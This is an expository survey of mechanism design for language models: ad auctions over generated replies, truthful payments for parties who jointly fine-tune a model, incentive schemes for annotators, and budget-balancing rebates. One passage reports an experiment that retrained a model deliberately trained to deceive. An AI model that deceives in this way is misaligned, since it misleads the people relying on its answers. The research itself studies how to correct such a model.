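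These experiments measure speed, value and revenue. They don't test lying, which the proof already covers. The advertisers' scores come from a formula that uses each advertiser's language model to estimate how strongly the advertiser prefers one reply to another. The estimate is correct only up to an unknown scale, which is the penalty used to train that model. Soumalias and colleagues set the scale to 1 for everyone. Because the scale matters for payments, real advertisers would have to state what a point of score is worth in money.

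### Bidding for one token at a time

Soumalias and colleagues were responding to *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2023), which proposes an auction for every token, the word or piece of a word that a language model adds at each step. Each advertiser has its own language model and submits a single number as its bid. The platform combines the models' probabilities for the next token, weighted by the bids, and draws a token from the result.

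Dütting and colleagues don't have advertisers put a value on text. They assume only that an advertiser prefers one distribution over the next token to another if every token's probability is closer to the one its own model gives, without overshooting. If its model gives two tokens 60% and 40%, it prefers 70/30 to 80/20. The assumption doesn't rank 50/50 against 80/20, because they lie on opposite sides of 60/40.

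Payments work like those in a second-price auction. For each random number the platform draws, there is a threshold bid below which the advertiser gets a token it wants less and above which it gets one it wants more. An advertiser that bids more than the threshold pays the threshold. Suppose advertiser 1's model gives the token "Alpha" a probability of 80%, advertiser 2's model gives it 20%, and both bid 1. With simple averaging, "Alpha" comes up half the time. Advertiser 1 pays nothing if "Alpha" would have come up without its bid. If "Alpha" comes up only because of its bid, it pays the lowest bid that would have been enough. Its average payment per token is about 0.116.

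This payment works if the combined probabilities are a weighted average of the models' probabilities. Dütting and colleagues show that it doesn't work for the other natural rule, which averages the logarithms of the probabilities. If one model gives three tokens 50%, 40% and 10% and the other gives them 50%, 10% and 40%, equal bids give the first token a 56% probability, more than either advertiser wants. An advertiser that raises its bid from zero can therefore move that token's probability away from the 50% it wants. Averaging logarithms corresponds to adding up reward models and fine-tuning with a KL penalty, so the token auction's payments don't work for the training rule that Sun and colleagues use.

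The platform must also know each advertiser's true model. Dütting and colleagues justify this by arguing that nobody could usefully misreport something as opaque as a language model. Soumalias and colleagues reply that the auction is easy to manipulate without this assumption, and the example supports them. If advertiser 1 submits a model that always chooses "Alpha" and still bids 1, "Alpha" comes up 60% of the time and the advertiser pays 0.155 on average. With its true model, it would have to bid 2 to get 60%, and it would pay 0.259. Such a lie is harder to plan over a long text, where each token changes what comes after it, but parties that supply their own reward models for fine-tuning don't face that difficulty.

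Soumalias and colleagues also point to an "exposure problem" in the token auction. An advertiser may pay for every token of "For the cheapest flights to Hawaii, book via" and then lose the next one, which would have been its name. But the token auction needs much less computing. For a 200-token reply with two advertisers, Soumalias and colleagues count 400 model evaluations in the token auction and 4,060 in MOSAIC with 20 candidates.

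Dütting and colleagues demonstrated the auction with a modified version of Google's Bard and made-up brands. As an airline's bid rose relative to a resort's, the ads went from promoting only the resort, to promoting both, to promoting only the airline. With two competing hotels, "Beta Resort" and "Gamma Hotel", simple averaging sometimes produced brands that neither had asked for, such as "Gamma Resort".

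### When parties know something the others don't

In all of these auctions, each party's value depends only on its own preferences. But a party may also know facts that affect everyone, such as what the user is likely to want. *Data-Driven Mechanism Design* (Bergemann, Bojko and colleagues, 2024) studies parties with both kinds of private information.

VCG payments no longer ensure truthful reports when one party's report affects the estimates of the others' values. They normally work because a party's report cannot change the total value the others would have had without that party, or how the provider measures their losses. But if a music school's report also reveals that the user is a beginner, the platform revises its estimates of the other advertisers' values. Those estimates determine the school's bill, so the school has a reason to distort what it says about the user.

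Bergemann and colleagues show that no mechanism based only on the parties' messages can always reach the best outcome when parties have rich private information of this sort. In their solution, the platform chooses a reply, observes the user's engagement with it, and uses that engagement to calculate payments that extend VCG. Honesty is then an equilibrium, meaning that each party does best by being honest if the others are honest. This is weaker than the dominant-strategy guarantee.

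Soumalias and colleagues say that Bergemann and colleagues' setting is more general than their own, because an advertiser's information can improve the reply for the user and the penalty can be any measure of distance from the reference model. They also say that Bergemann and colleagues don't consider how to implement such a mechanism in practice.

### Later auctions

*Token-Level Advertising* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a work in progress from August, is the closest successor to both MOSAIC and the token auction. Its mechanism generates the reply one token at a time, as the token auction does, but uses a KL penalty and payments like MOSAIC's. Only one advertiser wins each reply, and only the winner benefits from it.

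The platform keeps a running probability that each advertiser will win. At each step it picks an advertiser at random according to these probabilities, lets that advertiser's ideal model write the next token, and raises the probability of the advertisers whose models were most likely to write that token. At the end it draws the winner. The chance that advertiser i wins with reply y is proportional to π₀(y) · exp(rᵢ(y)/λ), so the draw works like MOSAIC's but picks a reply and an advertiser together.

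Before each token, every advertiser reports what each possible continuation would be worth to it. The platform checks these values for consistency with a record of the advertiser's earlier reports, so an advertiser cannot raise its stated value once the text favours it. Under the basic rule, the payment rises when a token improves an advertiser's prospects and falls when one worsens them, which addresses the exposure problem. A variant charges only the winner. Liu and colleagues prove that honest reporting is best at every step, and that an honest advertiser never has an expected loss if its rewards are not negative. The design's welfare loss is at most λ times the logarithm of the number of advertisers, or about 1.1λ for three.

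They tested it with Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, on search questions about workouts, vacations and cars:

| Method | Welfare | Revenue | Reply quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price auction between finished replies, one per advertiser | 0.508 | 0.750 | 65.6 |
| MOSAIC | 0.439 | 0.527 | 60.4 |
| Liu and colleagues' auction | 0.521 | 0.831 | 66.5 |

The comparison with MOSAIC isn't quite fair, because MOSAIC maximizes the sum of all advertisers' rewards, while the test counts only the winner's. The first row is more informative. When each advertiser submits its preferred reply and the right to show one is sold, welfare comes within 0.013 of the new auction's. The values come from a prediction model, not from real users.

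Advertisers also can't calculate values for thousands of possible next tokens, so in practice the platform trains a model to report for them. The truthfulness guarantee then applies to reports the platform itself produces, and the proof for the version that charges only the winner assumes those reports are exact.

Most other proposals from 2026 sell something smaller than a whole reply. In *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), advertisers bid by genre for slots in a reply. *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising* (2026) holds a separate auction for each segment of text. In *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (2026), brands bid for the number of the model's internal neurons that the platform adjusts in their favour. When a bid is a single number, the test for truthful payments is much simpler than cyclic monotonicity. As *Evaluating and Pricing Advertisements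 in AI-Generated Responses* (2026) explains, a higher bid must never lower the expected engagement with the ad.

Other papers focus on the amount of computation required. *Incentive-Aware Multi-Fidelity Optimization for Generative Advertising in Large Language Models* (2026) combines the search for the best ad with the calculation of VCG-type payments. *A Truthful-in-Expectation 2-Approximation for Pair-Specific Cascade Auctions in AI-Generated Content* (2026) presents an auction that guarantees only an outcome within a factor of two of the best.

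### From one reply to a lasting model

Hospitals could use MOSAIC in place of fine-tuning. The provider would collect each hospital's reward model once, generate several candidate replies to each doctor's question, and pick among them by their summed scores. With enough candidates, doctors would see the same replies as from the best fine-tuned model. The provider could also calculate exact payments from the same candidates, without training another model for each hospital. If the scores were between 0 and 1, as in Sun and colleagues' game, no honest hospital would expect a net loss. But the provider would have to generate perhaps 20 candidates for every reply, whereas fine-tuning is done only once.

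The provider could also list candidate models instead of candidate replies and draw one of them. The proof of truthfulness doesn't depend on what the entries are. But the guarantee that a party does no worse than zero holds only on average over the draw. An advertiser in a million auctions will get close to that average, while the hospitals might have to use the model from one unlucky draw for a year. They would do better if the provider picked the model with the highest objective, which also keeps reports truthful.

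Training differs from advertising in other ways too. An advertiser scores replies it can see, and its influence ends with the reply. A hospital's reward model has to score answers to questions nobody has asked yet, and fine-tuning on one kind of question can change the answers to others. A hospital that pays for shorter summaries might also get shorter advice on drug doses, for itself and everyone else. MOSAIC and Sun and colleagues both calculate payments one question at a time, which doesn't account for these side effects.

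An advertiser can quickly tell from clicks and sales what its influence was worth, and it can stop bidding the next day. Bergemann and colleagues' payments, and the reports that Liu and colleagues' platform learns to make, rely on this kind of evidence. A hospital that pays to change a model's priorities must wait much longer to find out whether the change has helped patients, and the change remains in the model after the hospital leaves.

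Auctions for replies could also affect training, because developers often train new models on the replies of older ones. If a platform trained its next model on replies chosen by auction, the advertisers would influence that model too, even though they had paid only for the replies.

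## Should the parties be charged, or paid for their feedback?

The affine-maximizer payment either charges a party or charges it nothing. That suits a hospital that commissions a model and expects to pay for it, but most of the people whose preferences train language models are contract annotators, who expect to be paid. The provider can adapt the rule to pay them without weakening their incentive to report honestly.

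### Turning a charge into a wage

The affine-maximizer payment belongs to a larger family named after Theodore Groves. In this family, party i receives

tᵢ = J₋ᵢ(π) + hᵢ

where J₋ᵢ(π) is the training objective without party i's own reward, and hᵢ is any amount the provider computes from the other parties' reports alone. Party i's utility is then J(π) + hᵢ, so the earlier proof that honesty is best still holds, whether hᵢ makes the transfer a charge or a payment. Setting hᵢ = −J₋ᵢ(π₋ᵢ) gives the affine-maximizer charge.

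If hᵢ is zero in the garden bench example, each neighbour receives the sum of the other two's values. That sum is negative for Ana, so she still pays 22 euros, while Ben receives 18 and Chloe 20. All three end up at +8 and none can gain by lying, but someone outside the group has to put in 16 euros.

For annotators, a flat fee is simpler. With the KL penalty and scores between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's lemma implies that the charge to a party of size wᵢ can't exceed wᵢ²/(8λ). For one annotator (wᵢ = 1) and λ = 0.5, that limit is 0.25. If the provider pays each annotator 0.25 and subtracts the charge, no annotator ever owes money. In the running example, party A prefers response x to y by 0.6 points, and party B prefers y to x by 0.3. With the fee, A receives 0.163 after the charge if it reports honestly and 0.039 if it exaggerates as far as it can.

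If A says it likes both responses equally, it is paid the full 0.25, so the highest payment goes to an annotator whose report changes nothing. A still prefers to be honest, because influence over the model is worth more to it than the lost pay, but only by 0.087. If A values the effort of reading the two responses at more than that, it does better to mark them as equal without reading them.

An annotator who will never use the model has even less reason to read the responses. The annotator gains nothing from any version of the model, so the honest report under this payment rule is indifference. The provider hired the annotator to judge which response is better, but under this rule annotators report only how much they have at stake.

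### Pooling opinions, with a cost for moving the pool

*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, by Chanwoo Park and colleagues, applies charges of this kind to annotators who do care how the model turns out. Each annotator gives a probability for each response, such as 60% for the first and 40% for the second, instead of picking one. The provider pools these probabilities into a single distribution, draws the winning response from it, and trains the model on the result with direct preference optimization.

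Pooled opinions are easy to manipulate. In Park and colleagues' example, one annotator's opinion of two responses is 60/40 and everyone else's is 20/80. The provider takes the lowest probability that anyone gave to each response and rescales, which gives 33/67. If the dissenter reports about 87/13 instead, the pool becomes 60/40, matching the dissenter's true opinion no matter how many annotators disagree.

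To prevent this, the provider picks a measure of distance d between opinions and chooses the pooled opinion p with the smallest total distance to the reports Pⱼ. Annotator i then bears a cost equal to the harm done to the others:

cᵢ = Σ d(Pⱼ, p) − min over q of Σ d(Pⱼ, q)

where both sums leave out annotator i. This is the VCG charge, with distances in place of values. An annotator's utility is minus the distance between the pool and its true opinion, minus this cost. Park and colleagues prove that honesty is then a dominant strategy and that the pooled opinion is the best one for the group (their Theorem 5.1).

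Suppose the dissenter faces only one other annotator, and the provider averages their two opinions, which corresponds to measuring distance by KL divergence. If the dissenter reports honestly, the pool is 40/60. The dissenter then loses 0.081 from the pool's distance to its opinion and bears a cost of 0.092, for a total of 0.173. If it reports 100/0 instead, the pool matches its opinion and the distance is zero, but the cost, and therefore the total, rises to 0.335.

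Theorem 5.2 covers a whole family of pooling rules, in which the probability of a response is proportional to

(P₁(a)^α + … + Pₙ(a)^α)^(1/α)

With α = 1 this is the plain average, and as α approaches zero it becomes the geometric mean. The lower α is, the more the pool follows whoever likes a response least. For every nonzero α, Park and colleagues give a matching distance, a variant of the Rényi divergence. For the geometric mean the theorem uses the KL divergence, but this works only if the provider measures from the pooled opinion to the annotator's. The average requires the opposite direction. The lowest-probability rule, which Park and colleagues use to illustrate the problem, is the limit as α falls towards minus infinity. The distance grows without bound in that limit, so the theorem gives no cost for this rule.

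Computing the payments takes only a simple optimization for each pooled opinion, with no extra training run. But the proof requires an annotator's dissatisfaction to be the same distance that the provider minimizes, so a provider that switches from the average to the geometric mean must also assume that annotators' dissatisfaction takes a different form. Opinions also don't include how much an annotator cares about the outcome. If the dissenter in the two-person example cares twice as much as the formula assumes, its total loss is 0.254 when it reports honestly and only 0.226 when it claims 73/27.

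Park and colleagues acknowledge that most RLHF pipelines impose no such costs. They think charging them would be reasonable where a single model has to serve everyone, and suggest that a government regulating large models could collect them as taxes. Companies such as OpenAI, they add, could use "personalized and strategic (negative) payment". This would be easier with a fee from the Groves family, because the company could deduct the cost from a wage. But an annotator who loses pay for moving the pooled result away from colleagues' views may well see the deduction as a fine for disagreeing.

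### Steering the model and skimping on the work

A party who wants to steer the model reads the responses carefully and then misreports, while one who wants easy money doesn't read them at all. The two respond to different payments, although papers on annotators' incentives often treat them as one problem of dishonest feedback. Externality charges, such as those of Park and colleagues, work on the party who wants influence, and they assume that forming an opinion takes no effort.

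Research on careless answers makes the opposite assumption. *Buying Private Data without Verification* (2014) points out that the models in this literature assume people care only about their payment, not about how their answers are used. Such annotators have no reason to steer the AI model, but they need to be paid to put in effort.

One such reason is a bonus for passing checks. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025), a company can examine only n of an annotator's answers and pays a bonus if they pass a statistical test. Such a test ordinarily improves exponentially as n grows, but when the annotator responds strategically, the rate is only 1/√(n log n), so going from 100 checks to 400 improves it by a factor of a little over two. The paper concludes that the check questions should have near-certain answers and look like ordinary ones. In its experiments,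 questions chosen this way revealed annotators' behaviour better than the usual survey method of telling people to tick a particular box.

This catches lazy annotators but not those trying to steer the model. An annotator who wants to pull the model towards a political view can answer the obvious questions correctly and lie only on the contested ones, where the company has no certain answer to check against.

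Peer prediction compares one person's report with other people's, so it doesn't need known answers. It dates from a 2005 paper by Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser. *Carrot and Stick* (2024) adapts it to comparisons between responses, with a bonus and a penalty computed from three people's reports. Transitivity can link the reports. If Ana finds response x better than y, other people are more likely to prefer a third response z to y than to prefer z to x. So when Ana reports that x is better, the provider can pay her 1 if a second person prefers z to y and deduct 1 if a third person prefers z to x. When she reports that y is better, the provider does the reverse.

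Suppose everyone's true scores for x, y and z are 1, 0 and 0.5. Under the Bradley–Terry model, z beats y 62% of the time and beats x 38% of the time, so Ana earns 0.24 on average by reporting that x is better. If she flips a coin instead, she earns 0 on average. *Carrot and Stick* proves that honesty is an equilibrium under its own rule, and that no other equilibrium pays people more. It tests the method on data about preferences for sushi and music.

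If Ana prefers y but knows that most people prefer x, an honest report loses her 0.24 on average, while reporting x earns her 0.24. The proof excludes this case by assuming that her own opinion is a clue to other people's. That assumption is often reasonable when annotators judge which of two answers is clearer. But if five hospitals have different specialities, each knows that its preferences are unusual, and the payment would reward it for hiding them.

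*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies peer prediction to language models' answers instead of people's. Qiu, Carroll and Allen think the biggest barrier to using peer prediction in practice is its assumption that everyone starts from the same beliefs. In their method, a small model estimates the probability of one participant's answer before and after seeing another's, and the second participant's score is how much the logarithm of that probability rises. An informative answer helps predict the others and so scores well. In one experiment, they used these scores to retrain an 8-billion-parameter model that had been deliberately trained to deceive. It recovered most of its lost truthfulness, although the scoring model had only 135 million parameters.

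Qiu and colleagues also prove that honesty remains an approximate equilibrium when beliefs differ, provided the groups of participants and scorers are large and drawn from the same population. If there are two possible answers, and the two constants that measure how informative answers are and how far beliefs differ add up to 1, the theorem requires about 630 participants and as many scorers to ensure with 95% confidence that nobody can gain more than 0.1 by lying. A large annotation workforce could meet that requirement, but five hospitals could not.

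### Rewarding accuracy with influence

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, reward accurate annotators with influence instead of money. They object that payments involve complicated billing, and that existing payment schemes cover only a single round of feedback, while real annotators give feedback repeatedly.

In their scheme, each annotator states the probability that one response is better than another, and the provider averages these using a weight for each annotator. Everyone starts with a weight of 1. After each round, the provider learns which response really was better, as 1 or 0, and updates the weights:

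new weight = old weight × (1 − α · average squared error)

where α is a small constant that sets the size of the penalty. The squared error makes honesty the best policy for someone who wants as much weight as possible. An annotator who is 70% sure expects a squared error of 0.21 by saying 70%, and 0.30 by saying 100%.

Cruder rules don't have this property. Hao and Duan consider one that gives a weight of 1 for an error of at most 0.2, 0.5 for a larger error of up to 0.5, and 0 for anything above that. An annotator who is 60% sure expects a weight of 0.3 if they say so and 0.6 if they claim to be at least 80% sure.

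Regret is the amount by which the pooled answers' total squared error exceeds that of the single best annotator, whom the provider could have identified only in hindsight. Over T rounds with N annotators, regret is at most 3√(T·ln N/2), so the average per round shrinks towards zero as T grows. With the plain average or the median, regret can instead grow in proportion to T.

Under the square-root bound, however, the average excess error falls slowly. With five annotators and 500 rounds, the bound allows an average excess error of up to 0.12 per round, about half the error of someone who always answers 50%. Hao and Duan suggest weekly rounds, so 500 rounds would take more than nine years. In their simulations, the weights settled within 500 rounds, with the most accurate of five annotators holding over 90% of the total. When the provider could ask only one annotator per round, that annotator's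 share took 2,500 rounds to reach nearly 80%.

All of this requires someone to find out which response was better. In 2024, Hao and Duan used customers' experience with the model to determine this. Their 2026 extension, *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, moves to questions with a physical answer, such as whether a road is congested. California's transport department can check this afterwards using nearly 40,000 detectors in the pavement. Hao and Duan note that ordinary crowdsourcing tasks have no such check.

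The extension also allows for faulty sensors. If the recorded answer is wrong with probability at most ε, an annotator's best report is within ε of its true belief, and the average regret rises by at most 2ε. For example, if the record is wrong 10% of the time, an annotator who is 90% sure of an answer should report 82%, because that answer will be recorded 82% of the time.

Whether a summary of a patient's notes should be technical or plain has no true answer, and less noisy data wouldn't supply one. If the provider treated customers' reactions as the truth, it would give the most weight to the annotator whose taste was closest to the customers'. Using the single best annotator as the benchmark makes sense for traffic, where the others are less accurate. On a question of values, the same rule would gradually give one annotator all the influence.

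Hao and Duan also assume that annotators want weight for its own sake. An annotator who wants to change the model could build up weight by answering checkable questions well, then use it on the questions nobody can check.

### What payment-free methods give up

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Thomas Kleine Buening and colleagues, deals with annotators who want to steer the final model. It objects in a single clause, without further argument, that payments are often impractical. The objection seems strongest for volunteers and ordinary users, whom the provider would have to start billing. It is weaker for contract annotators, who are already on a payroll, and for hospitals that already share the cost of training.

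The paper does show, more fully than its objection, why a provider might want payments. In one of its examples, two annotators have these values for two responses:

| | Response a | Response b |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Annotator 2 | 0.5 | 0 |

The provider should choose a, which has the higher total. If annotator 1 falsely claims that a is worth nothing to it, the provider chooses b, and annotator 1 is better off by 0.25. With a VCG charge, annotator 1 would pay nothing if it reported honestly and end up with 0.5. If it lied, it would pay 0.5 and end up with 0.25.

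Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that without payments, a provider can't guarantee both exact truthfulness and good results. With k annotators, any strategyproof method can end up with as little as 1/k of the best possible average reward, however much data it collects. The proof treats training as a vote, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem leaves only methods that always follow the same annotator or always choose between the same two options, and both kinds can turn out badly for almost everybody.

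Their own method is therefore only approximately truthful. It assumes that each annotator's reward is a weighted sum of known features of a response, such as its length. The provider estimates each annotator's weights from their comparisons, takes the median weight for each feature, and trains the model using the most pessimistic medians the data allow.

A median is hard to manipulate. If three annotators give brevity weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.8, the median is 0.1, and it stays there if the third annotator claims a weight of 8. But the third annotator's strong preference then counts for no more than a weak one. A provider that wanted to maximize the total reward would use the average, 0.3. The median works well only if it is close to the average.

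The method also assumes that the provider can adjust every feature independently. This is a strong assumption for text, because a response can't be as short as possible and also as detailed as possible. When it holds, the most an annotator can gain by lying shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons each annotator makes.

If everyone is honest, the loss in average reward is roughly at most √(d/k) + k·√(d/n), where d is the number of features, leaving out constants and a factor for how well the comparisons cover the possible responses. With two features and five hospitals, the first term alone is 0.63, and more data doesn't reduce it. With 100 annotators it falls to 0.14, but getting the second term down to 0.1 then takes 2 million comparisons from each annotator. These are upper limits, and the method may do much better in practice, but the paper includes no experiments.

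## Where does the money go, and can the payments balance?

Payment-free methods give up quality in the trained model. Affine-maximizer payments keep the quality but take money from the parties. In the running example, with honest reports, party A pays 0.087 and party B pays 0.019, leaving them with 0.700 and 0.787. If there were no payments and both exaggerated, they would get 0.700 and 0.850. Honesty raises their combined reward by 0.044, but the payments total 0.107, so unless some of the money is returned, the pair would do better with no payments and exaggerated reports.

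### Parties who agree also pay

In the garden bench example, Ana pays because Ben and Chloe want something else. With a shared model, a party can owe money even when everyone wants the same thing. Suppose B has the same scores as A, 1 for x and 0.4 for y. With either party alone, the model would produce x 76.9% of the time, and with both it produces x 91.7% of the time. Each party's presence raises the other's reward by 0.089 but raises the distance penalty by 0.127, so each pays the difference, 0.038, and the provider collects 0.077 in total.

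The parties pay for a loss to an imaginary participant who wants the model to stay close to the reference. No real party bears this loss, so none has an obvious claim to the money. Under the KL formula, every party that isn't indifferent makes a positive payment, so the provider collects money unless all the parties are indifferent.

### Why the provider can't just hand it back

Splitting the 0.107 equally would give each party 0.053, but it can reward exaggeration, because a party's report affects how much the provider collects and therefore the party's own share. If A exaggerates by reporting (1, 0), the total rises to 0.223 and A's half to 0.112. A then ends up with 0.782, compared with 0.753 if it is honest.

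The same problem arises if the provider puts the payments towards the training bill that the parties share. Suppose training costs 0.5, the provider deducts the 0.107, and A and B split the remaining 0.393 equally. A's share of the bill then falls by half of any extra money that A causes the provider to collect. This has the same effect as splitting the payments equally, so A again gains 0.029 by exaggerating. To keep reports honest, the provider has to set each party's share of the bill in advance, regardless of how much the payments bring in.

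Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved in 1979 that, if the parties' values are unrestricted, no mechanism can be truthful, always pick the outcome with the highest total value, and have payments that always sum to zero. *Efficiency and Budget Balance in General Quasi-linear Domains* (Nath and Sandholm, 2016) states the result in this form.

Rewards in fine-tuning are restricted, but four cases are enough to show that A and B face the same obstacle. The table gives the total the provider collects in each case:

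| | B reports (0.7, 1) | B is indifferent |
|---|---|---|
| A reports (1, 0.4) | 0.107 | 0.076 |
| A is indifferent | 0.022 | 0 |

Under Sun and colleagues' uniqueness result, the provider can change A's charge only by an amount that depends solely on B's report, and B's charge only by an amount that depends solely on A's report. This gives four possible adjustments, two for each party. Each applies once across the top-left and bottom-right cases and once across the other two, so the adjustments change both diagonal totals by the same amount. The payments can therefore balance in every case only if the two totals are equal before adjustment. They are 0.107 and 0.098, so no truthful payment rule balances in every case.

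The mismatch is small, which suggests that a rule could come close to balancing the payments. For example, the provider could refund to each party what the other would have paid if the first had been indifferent. A would get back 0.022 and B 0.076, leaving a surplus of only 0.009. But if both parties had A's scores, the provider would collect 0.077 and refund 0.152, so it would need 0.075 of outside money. A rule that never needs outside money would have to refund less in such cases.

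### Rebates that ignore the party's own report

To keep reporting truthful, a party's rebate can depend only on the other parties' reports. *Optimal Decision-Making With Minimal Waste* (Cavallo, 2006) describes a rebate that meets this condition and never causes a deficit. For each party, the provider holds the other reports fixed and finds the smallest total it could have collected across all the reports that party might have made. The party gets 1/n of this amount, where n is the number of parties. It can't influence its own rebate, and the n rebates together can't exceed the total actually collected because none of the minimum totals does.

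In the running example, the rebates work out as follows:

1. Given B's report, the smallest possible total is 0.021, which the provider would collect if A reported about (0.98, 1). A gets half, or 0.011.
2. Given A's report, the smallest possible total is 0.070, which the provider would collect if B reported about (1, 0.74). B gets half, or 0.035.

The provider returns 0.046 of the 0.107 and has to get rid of the other 0.061. B gets back more than it paid, because A's strong preference guarantees a sizeable total whatever B reports. The parties now have 0.711 and 0.822, a total of 1.533, which is still below the 1.550 they would get by exaggerating without payments.

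Cavallo also proves that no such rebate is possible when values are unrestricted. In the garden bench example, each person could have made a report that left nobody pivotal, given the other two reports. Ana could have reported zero. Ben could have reported +13, and then the bench would have gone ahead even if any one of the three were left out. The smallest possible total payment is therefore zero for each of them, so none of Ana's 22 euros can be returned.

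The KL penalty removes this difficulty because any party that isn't indifferent moves a language model at least slightly, whereas a party may have no effect on the decision about a bench. Each such party therefore pays something whatever the others report. As long as at least one other party has a preference, the smallest possible total payment is above zero and some money can be returned.

The difficulty can return when the provider chooses from a fixed list of models. With the earlier list of five models, A pays 0.15 and B pays nothing. If A had reported B's scores, the provider would have picked the 25% model whether it counted both parties or only one, and nobody would have paid. B could likewise have made both payments zero, so neither party gets a rebate and the provider keeps all 0.15.

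Rebates work best in auctions, where only one bidder can win the item. In Cavallo's example, four bidders value an item at 10, 8, 5 and 4. The winner pays 8, and the rebates return 6.5 of that to the bidders. With n bidders, the amount left over is 2/n times the gap between the second and third bids, so 50 bidders always get back at least 96% of the payment. Guo and Conitzer (2009), in *Worst-case optimal redistribution of VCG payments in multi-unit auctions*, looked for the rebates that come closest to balance in the worst case when several copies of an item are for sale. The best rebate for each bidder is a weighted sum of the other bidders' ranked bids.

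No comparable formula seems to exist for fine-tuning, but automated search might make one easier to design. In *An Interpretable Automated Mechanism Design Framework with Large Language Models*, Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2025) had language models write candidate mechanisms as short programs, and a separate step repaired any that broke the rules. In auctions, this search rediscovered a known rebate rule.

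### Public projects, the closest relative

Everyone can use a shared model once it exists, so it resembles a bridge more than an auctioned item. In the standard public project problem, a project costs 1 and each of n parties values it at between 0 and 1. They build it if their values add up to at least 1, and otherwise each party keeps its 1/n share of the cost. Researchers measure a rebate rule by the fraction of the best possible total utility that the parties are guaranteed to keep after the surplus leaves the group.

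Cavallo's rebates are always zero here, since any party could have submitted a report that made nobody pivotal. With three parties, a truthful rule can guarantee at most 2/3 of the best possible total. The limit is higher for four and five parties, and nobody has found the exact optimum for larger groups. So five hospitals deciding only whether to commission a particular model could be sure of keeping more than two thirds of the best possible total. In 2012, Naroditskiy and colleagues conjectured limits that approach 1 as the group grows. But the best proven guarantee for arbitrary values stayed near 1/2 until October, when Guo (2026) proved in *Asymptotically Optimal Public Project Redistribution without Bounded Precision* that a truthful rule can get arbitrarily close to 1.

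The obstacle is that the ideal rebate to a party depends on the total of all the reports, including its own. Guo's rule replaces the party's own report with one drawn from the other parties' reports and averages over the possible draws. The error in this estimate depends on the total in a known way, so the rule estimates that error by the same method, then the error of the new estimate, and so on. After m rounds, the remaining error is at most 1/(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m) times the average report, plus a small error that arises because each party's own report has to be left out of the draws. A final surcharge ensures the rule never runs a deficit.

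Guo says that the guarantee is informative only for populations in the thousands. Even with the best number of rounds, his formula guarantees a share above zero only when there are at least about 10,000 parties, and it exceeds the older guarantee of 1/2 only when there are more than 100 trillion. The rule may do better than its proven bound, but for now the result is of theoretical interest and has little practical use for hospitals.

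Guo leaves open whether the method helps in other problems where the ideal rebate depends on a total that includes the party's own report. Fine-tuning is such a problem, because the trained model depends on the reports only through their weighted sum. But that sum contains a separate score for every possible response, while the total in Guo's proof is a single number.

### Balancing with shared beliefs

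The expected-externality mechanism, introduced by Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet in 1979, balances the payments exactly. It charges each party for the harm its report would cause the others *on average*, given what everyone believes about them, and pays that money to the other parties.

Suppose everyone believes that A is equally likely to have the scores (1, 0.4) or to be indifferent, and that B is equally likely to have the scores (0.7, 1) or to be indifferent. A's affine-maximizer payment would be 0.087 in one case and 0.076 in the other, so A pays B the average, 0.082. B likewise pays A 0.020. The net transfer from A to B is 0.061, and no money leaves the pair. A ends up with 0.726 and B with 0.868, so both do better than they would by exaggerating when there are no payments.

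The amount A receives depends only on B's report, so A can't inflate it. But honesty is now only an equilibrium, and it also depends on the beliefs being right. If A knew B's scores for certain, it would do best to claim that y is worth about 0.31 to it. A would gain about 0.001 here, but the gain could be larger in other cases.

The mechanism also requires the provider to know what the parties believe about each other. Cavallo warns that serious incentive problems can arise if the provider learns these beliefs from repeated use, presumably because parties could then distort their current reports to influence later charges. He also notes that the mechanism can leave a party worse off than if it had stayed out.

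Hellwig (2021), in *Public-Good Provision with Macro Uncertainty about Preferences*, shows that the dependence on beliefs is hard to avoid. He studies public projects whose value to everyone depends partly on a shared unknown, such as the state of the economy. With more than two parties, no rule that treats them alike can always make the best decision, balance the budget and keep honesty optimal whatever the parties believe about the unknown.

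The provider can also balance the payments by disregarding one party's preferences and giving that party the others' payments. Nath and Sandholm call this party a sink. They prove that when values have upper and lower limits, every truthful, balanced mechanism that treats the options alike and doesn't choose at random must have a sink.

If B is the sink, the provider trains on A's scores alone, and A pays B 0.076. The last column of the table gives the training objective, computed with the true scores:

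| Arrangement | Chance of x | A ends up with | B ends up with | Leaves the pair | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No payments, both exaggerate | 0.500 | 0.700 | 0.850 | 0 | 1.550 |
| Affine-maximizer payments | 0.646 | 0.700 | 0.787 | 0.107 | 1.572 |
| The same with Cavallo's rebates | 0.646 | 0.711 | 0.822 | 0.061 | 1.572 |
| Expected externality | 0.646 | 0.726 | 0.868 | 0 | 1.572 |
| B is the sink | 0.769 | 0.785 | 0.845 | 0 | 1.555 |

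The parties' combined result is best when B is the sink, because nobody pays for B's pull back towards the reference model. The downside appears in the objective, which includes the distance penalty. The provider must also name the sink before it sees the reports. If it had chosen A, the objective would have been 1.485, worse than when both parties lie.

Ignoring one party's report matters less when there are many parties. Nath and Sandholm show that the worst-case loss per party shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of parties. With only two options, choosing the ignored party, or sink, at random halves that loss. In their experiments with real data, the loss from a simple random rule was 5 to 100 times smaller than the worst case.

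A provider could also use a computer to search for the best balanced mechanism. According to Conitzer's *Open problem* (2026), linear programming finds it quickly if there are few parties, a finite list of possible reports with known probabilities, and a finite list of outcomes, and if the mechanism may choose outcomes by lottery. The hospitals would probably want to avoid lotteries, but it is an open question whether a fast method exists without them.

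### Do the payments cover the cost of training?

The training bill doesn't enter the formula for the affine-maximizer payment, so A and B pay 0.107 whether training costs 0.01 or 10.

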